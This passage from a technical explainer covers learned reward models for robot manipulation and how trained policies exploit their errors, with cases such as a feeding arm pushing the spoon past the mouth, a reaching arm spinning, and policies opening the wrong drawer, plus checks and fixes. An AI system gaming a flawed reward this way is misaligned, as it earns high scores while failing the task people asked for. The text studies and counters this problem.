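where $t$ is roughly how many steps a direct trip to the goal would take from the start. If $t$ is 20, the same square has a potential of −18 before the first flag and −6 after the third. An agent can therefore walk back across squares it has already visited without losing the credit for its flags.

A grid program can count the flags, but a robot has to infer what it has already done from what it has seen. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of washing a cup. Neither the cup's position nor a successful washing movement establishes that the cup is clean. The robot needs a record of the completed steps and some observable test of cleanliness.

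Current reward models keep only part of such a record. PROGRESSOR receives the first and goal images as well as the current one, but in the cup task all three can be the same. Its developers say it is unsuitable for tasks in which the same images recur. They suggest predicting several possible progress values instead of one, but the network would still need the history to choose between them. SOLE-R1 uses its previous score, which can show that the cup has been rinsed. If that score was wrong, the error can carry over to the next one, so Schroeder and colleagues sometimes left the previous score out during training. SOLE-R1 also misses barely visible changes, such as a pressed switch.

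Giving a model more frames isn't always enough. When GPT-5 and Gemini scored ten simple Meta-World tasks, adding the first frame to the current and previous ones didn't improve the robots' success and sometimes reduced it. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a score learned from frame order can reward a regrasp whether or not it helps with the task. A model that first writes out the procedure can reward a regrasp that the procedure includes, but if the procedure is wrong, the score will rise smoothly as the robot follows the wrong steps.

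The policy needs the history as well. If the reward model tracks whether the cup is clean but the policy receives only the current image of the cup in the gripper, the same action in the same image sometimes raises the reward and sometimes lowers it. The learning algorithm can't distinguish this variation from noise, and more training won't remove it. The robot can learn when to go to the sink and when to go to the shelf only if the policy's input includes earlier frames or the current stage.

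## Why a trained policy may learn the wrong task

A policy can learn reliable behaviour that scores highly but isn't the requested task. This usually happens because the learned reward misgeneralises, meaning it is right on the recordings it was learned from but wrong on states the policy reaches later. The training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, so these errors lead to reward hacking without any intent on the policy's part.

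### Why training finds the errors

The successful door videos fit a reward for either the door's angle or the hand's closeness to the handle, so a network could learn closeness by mistake. This mistake would never show if the robot only repeated the demonstrated movement. It shows during training, because the quickest way to a high score is then to grip the handle and stay there without opening the door.

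Training also makes errors that set a reward too high matter more than errors that set it too low. The policy does a behaviour more often when its reward is too high. When the reward is too low, the policy does the behaviour less often, so the error has little further effect. Suppose 100 behaviours are all worth 0.5, and each learned score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.75 on average, and a policy that maximises the score will choose the behaviour with that score, although it is no better than the rest.

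Many errors are systematic and come from correlations in the training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term causal confusion for a model's reliance on such a correlation, and reward confusion when the model is a reward. A well-known related problem occurs in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training and agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. The reward in CoinRun was correct, so a policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward has no errors. When the reward is learned, it can also contain the same kind of mistake.

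### Three tasks with a known reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on simulated tasks with a known true reward. A two-jointed arm had to reach a target, and a larger robot arm had to feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then produced worse rollouts by replacing between 20% and 100% of its actions with random ones. They paired 324 rollouts in every possible way, which gave 52,326 comparisons, and used the true reward to decide which rollout in each pair was better.

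A small network then learned a reward from the comparisons. It used the same formula as *Rank2Reward*, but applied it to the total rewards of two rollouts instead of the scores of two frames. Finally, a new policy trained on this reward for a million steps.

These conditions were much more favorable than those for learning from a dozen videos of successful demonstrations. The data included failures of every degree, the labels were all correct, and the network received exact positions and forces instead of images. The table shows how well the learned reward ordered new pairs of rollouts and how often the resulting policies succeeded.

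| Task | Pairs ordered correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A weak training algorithm can't explain the failures, because the algorithm did find behaviour with a high learned reward. In feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward averaged a total of 277 on that reward. The policy trained on the true reward fed well but averaged less than half as much, at 124.

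The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's mouth and then on past the head. In most of the training rollouts the spoon approached from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower signed distance to the mouth instead of a lower absolute distance. The signed distance is 10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and −5 when the spoon is 5 cm beyond it, so moving past the mouth earns a higher reward than stopping there.

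The policy trained on the reaching task learned to fold the arm up and spin it. High speed and high reward were slightly correlated in the training rollouts, and spinning produced speeds far above any in the data. The learned reward had correctly scored a folded arm lower than a successful reach in the test pairs, but none of those pairs included an arm spinning that fast.

Removing inputs unrelated to the true reward, such as joint speeds, helped a great deal in the reaching task. It didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the true reward depends on.

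Missing inputs caused a different error. In a separate set of runs, a robot trained with a reward model that lacked information about the food learned to spill the food and then bring the empty spoon to the mouth. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had that information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food itself. The reward model therefore needed information about the food even though the policy did not. This matters for perceptual rewards because a camera often can't see what is in a spoon, a drawer or a closed hand.

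Tien and colleagues also tried two remedies. In one, they subtracted a penalty from the reward when the robot's states looked unlike the training data, but the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well, and the results got worse. In the other, they repeated the process 50 times, each time adding comparisons with ten rollouts from the latest policy. The learned reward still ordered test pairs well, but the policy still performed poorly.

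This problem doesn't always occur. In a simulated running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right with the two larger datasets. Rewards that combine several conditions seem harder to learn. Scratching, for example, requires contact, movement and limited force at the same time, and success rose sharply only when the network received a ready-made signal that a scratch had happened.

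### Low error and high regret

Regret measures what a mistaken reward costs. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected true return of policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, then

$$\text{Regret}(\pi)=J(\pi^*)-J(\pi).$$

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result that a learned reward function with low error on its training distribution does not guarantee low regret for a policy trained on it.

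Suppose a robot opens a door in 500 of 1,000 recorded rollouts, which have a true value of 1, and fails in the other 500, which have a value of 0. The learned reward is exactly right for 999 rollouts, but it gives a score of 1.1 to one failure in which the gripper covers the handle. The average error is only 0.0011. However, a policy that maximises the learned reward will cover the handle every time, so its true return is 0 and its regret is 1, the largest possible.

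The training error weights each kind of rollout by how often it appears in the data, and training the policy changes those weights. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error on the data, and suppose that no kind of rollout becomes more than $C$ times as frequent under the best policy or the trained one. The average error under either policy is then at most $C\varepsilon$. Since the trained policy has the highest learned return, its regret can't exceed

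$$C\varepsilon+C\varepsilon=2C\varepsilon.$$

The first term accounts for underrating the best policy, and the second for overrating the trained one. In the example, $C$ is 1,000, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.00005. If the data contained no rollout in which the gripper covers the handle, $C$ would be unbounded, and even a training error of zero would not bound the regret.

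In one measurement, Tien and colleagues used EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores differences of scale, to compare a small and a large reward network with the true reward. The large network was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states that policies reached in practice (0.707 against 0.598).

### The right action on the wrong drawer

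This kind of failure can go unnoticed if the policy also gets better at the real task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with current visual reward models. They instructed a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if it opened the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. An unsuccessful attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if it opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further.

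The starting policy, a diffusion policy trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in another 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained the whole action-generating network with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each run used 5,040 attempts. The reward was Robometer's predicted probability of success at the last of eight video frames. As a control, they repeated the training but used the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward.

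The table gives the changes in percentage points, measured over 512 test attempts per policy. The first and last rows are averages of five runs, and the others are averages of three.

| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

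Both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs. With true completion, the small rise in wrong-object failures was within the margin of error of 3.6 points. Because the task, starting policy and algorithm were the same, the difference must come from the reward. The table understates the problem because it leaves out successful attempts that also opened the upper drawer. Attempts that opened the upper drawer, successful or not, rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 points with true completion.

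Robometer's developers used the recipe in the third row for practice on a real arm, with a penalty for every step until the model detects success. Luo and colleagues applied its success test to 4,464 drawer attempts from related experiments. The test accepted 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the true successes. It also accepted the failures earlier, on average at step 236 of 300, compared with step 295 for the successes, so opening the wrong drawer would spare the robot many penalties.

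Robometer avoided RoboReward's wrong-object errors in the experiments of Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues. But the mismatched instructions in Robometer's training come from other recordings and usually describe quite different tasks. Luo and colleagues tested how much of the instruction affects the score by rescoring the same drawer videos with other instructions. With "pick up the cup", every group's average fell below 0.02. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. The score therefore depended on the kind of task and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named.

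The behaviour carried over to a physical arm when Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka Research 3 with a matching cabinet, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. The 14.2-point difference between the two rewards has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so training with Robometer fairly clearly led to more of these failures, though how many more is uncertain. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion, but these increases are small enough to be due to chance.

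### How a good average hid the fault

Robometer had passed the usual test of a reward, which is whether it separates successes from failures. A common measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850.

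Those attempts included 424 failures, of which 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 did something else, mostly making little progress. Robometer's AUROC for successes against the other failures was 0.914, but against wrong-object failures it was 0.539, hardly better than guessing. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures in each group:

$$\frac{72}{424}\times0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times0.914\approx0.850.$$

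Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. Other averages over mixed attempts can also hide such errors, including the agreement with human rankings that Tian and colleagues measured. A developer who then monitored training would have seen success rise by ten points and would have had no reason to look further.

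### Why both outcomes grew

Luo and colleagues explain the double increase with a simplified model of training that rewards the policy for a high score and charges it for moving away from its starting behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance. For a policy that produces rollout $\tau$ with probability $\pi(\tau)$, and a starting policy that produces it with probability $\pi_0(\tau)$,

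$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the new policy often does things that the old one rarely did. KL-regularised training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(\tau)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the learned reward of a whole rollout and $\beta$ is the price of changing. A large $\beta$ means weak optimisation. The solution is

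$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{M},$$

with $M$ chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for $r$, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_0)+\beta\log M$, and substitute it into the objective. The objective becomes $\beta\log M-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so $\pi_\beta$ is the best choice.

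Training therefore multiplies each rollout's share by the exponential of its score. Suppose successes always score 0.8, wrong-object failures 0.75 and other failures 0.2. With $\beta=1$, the multipliers are 2.23, 2.12 and 1.22. To get the new shares, multiply each old share by its multiplier and divide by 1.52, the average of the multipliers weighted by the old shares.

| Outcome | Score | Starting share | After training, $\beta=1$ | After training, $\beta=0.1$ |
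|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.80 | 17% | 25% | 66% |
| Wrong object | 0.75 | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| Other failure | 0.20 | 69% | 56% | 1% |

Successes have the highest score, yet wrong-object failures also increase, because both replace the low-scoring failures that made up most of the starting behaviour. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and the new share of an outcome $c$ is approximately

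$$p_0(c)\left(1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}\right),$$

where $p_0(c)$ is its starting share, $\bar r_c$ its average score and $\bar r$ the average over all rollouts. An outcome becomes more common if its average is above the overall one, which is 0.38 in the example. In the real drawer experiment, Robometer's averages were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall.

In the example, much stronger optimisation would eventually favour success, with the share of wrong-object failures falling to 6% at $\beta=0.02$. But that depends on every success scoring above every wrong-object failure. If wrong-object failures have the highest scores, strong optimisation makes them more common and successes rarer. This happened when Luo and colleagues trained a simpler policy that could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54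 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

The model only approximates the full experiments, because PPO limits each update rather than the total distance from the starting policy, and because training can create new behaviour while the model only reweights existing behaviour. For the first drawer experiment, the model implied a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, reasonably close to the 10.0 and 10.2 points measured over all eight Robometer runs. It was much further off for a classifier trained to detect success, implying a rise of 33 points in success when training produced 16.

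### A prediction made before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's rollouts, so it can serve as a check before training. Luo and colleagues tested it on a second task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. Robometer's scores also depended on position and were higher on average for stacks made with the cube from the second position. When the decoy was nearly the same red, position affected the scores more than choosing the right cube did.

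They wrote down a prediction for each of three arrangements before training.

| Arrangement | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | More | 20% | 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red and blue decoys | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, the policy made no wrong stacks when it was trained on true success instead. Swapping the two cubes, with the same reward model and instruction, was enough to make a harmful reward useful.

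To run the check, a developer records attempts by the starting policy, labels the outcomes, scores every attempt and compares the average scores. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, far fewer than a training run. On a physical robot, a person can label the outcomes from video. The check correctly predicted the direction in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main experiments, including seven before training. But the experiments cover only two tasks, and the same team designed the tasks and the check.

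It also requires two judgements. Someone has to think of the failure in advance, because an unlabelled kind of failure gets counted with the others, and then decide which outcomes it can replace. A wrong drawer can replace any other outcome, so its score should be compared with the overall average. A wrong stack mostly replaces a correct stack, so its score should be compared with the average for successes. With the target in the second position, wrong stacks averaged 0.52, below the 0.73 for correct ones but above the overall average of 0.34, so using the overall average would have raised a false alarm.

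### Putting the other objects back

Once the check has flagged a reward, training more gently only slows the rise in wrong-object failures. These failures increased throughout training as the policy moved further from the starting policy. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the problem worse, because most wrong-object failures then scored higher than successes.

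Luo and colleagues fix this by changing the images that the reward model receives. After each simulated attempt, the software restores the saved state for each of the eight frames and moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position. It leaves the robot and the named objects in place, renders the frames again and gives them to the unchanged Robometer. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened the upper one, the new frames show both drawers shut, so they show no progress to reward.

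On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average score of successes hardly changed, at 0.61. Three training runs on the re-rendered reward then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks fell from 20% to 0% and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with the ordinary Robometer score. Both groups succeeded about equally often.

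Two controls support the explanation. Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back still left 47 to 91 wrong stacks in 128 attempts, so re-rendering alone did not fix the problem. The second control was a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. On the drawers, training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer.

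The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore saved states and a list of the objects that each instruction names. A policy can train this way in simulation and then run on a real robot, as in the drawer experiment, but a robot that trains in the real world has no saved state from which to render new images. The method also doesn't suit tasks that require moving an object the instruction doesn't name, such as a box in front of the drawer, because the new images would put the box back in the way. Resetting the scene also hides side effects. If the robot opened the correct drawer but knocked a glass off the cabinet, the reward model would receive an image with the glass still standing.

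Another option, when labelled attempts are available, is to train a separate success classifier. Luo and colleagues fitted one to 384 simulated drawer attempts and used its output as the reward. Starting from a different drawer policy, training with this reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Robometer had raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. The classifier works only for its own task, so it lacks the main advantage of a general reward model.

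### Correcting the reward during practice

Resetting unnamed objects can't help when the robot acts on the right object but skips a step. Suppose the task is to open a drawer, put something inside and close it. A robot that closes the empty drawer leaves a final image much like that of a successful attempt. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a reward that depends on earlier frames and changes when the robot repeatedly scores high but fails the task.

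The model carries a memory of the video from one stretch of frames to the next. During training, the software cuts successful demonstrations into segments and swaps two neighbouring ones, for example to show opening, closing and then placing. The target score is zero from the first out-of-order segment onward. The trained model scored the correct version above a reordered one in 90% of test pairs, compared with 55% for ReWiND. Swapping segments leaves visible jumps in the video, which a model could use to detect the reordering. As a control, Chen, Cao and colleagues inserted matching segments from other demonstrations without changing the order. This lowered the average score by 0.05, compared with 0.40 for reordering.

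The correction during practice uses a true signal of success or failure at the end of each attempt. The software flags an attempt if it failed but its score rose above 0.65 at any point. After three flagged attempts in a row at the same task, the reward model takes one training step to reduce

$$L=\frac13\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j}R(o^{(j)}_{1:t})^2,$$

where $R(o^{(j)}_{1:t})$ is the score after $t$ frames of attempt $j$ and $T_j$ is that attempt's length. This pushes the scores of all frames in the three attempts towards zero. The reward stays fixed while the policy collects attempts and learns from them, and changes only between these rounds.

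In simulation, Chen, Cao and colleagues trained cloned policies further through practice on 18 long tasks that the reward model had not trained on. Average success rose from 7.8% to 31.8%, compared with 22.6% for practice with ReWiND's reward. Success was 24.3% without the reordered demonstrations and 28.4% when the success signal wasn't used to correct the dense reward. Practice with the success signal alone gave 6.8%, so the signal helped correct the dense reward but was too sparse to replace it. On a real arm, the full method succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND in 10, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

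Knowing that an attempt failed doesn't show which part went wrong. If the robot opened the drawer correctly and then closed it empty, the correction also lowers the score for opening it. Each correction step trains only on the three failures, without any demonstrations, so the reward can drift from what it had learned. Chen, Cao and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The correction is also slow to respond to a failure that is common but not dominant, because it requires three flagged attempts in a row. If each attempt independently has an 80% chance of being a high-scoring failure, the first correction comes after about five attempts on average. At 25%, roughly the rate at which the Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer in simulation, it comes after about 84. Practice on the real arm lasted 120 attempts per task, so such a failure might trigger one correction or none. Nobody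 has tested RoboLongR's correction on the drawer problem, where the rates of success and failure rise together and every success resets the count of flagged attempts.
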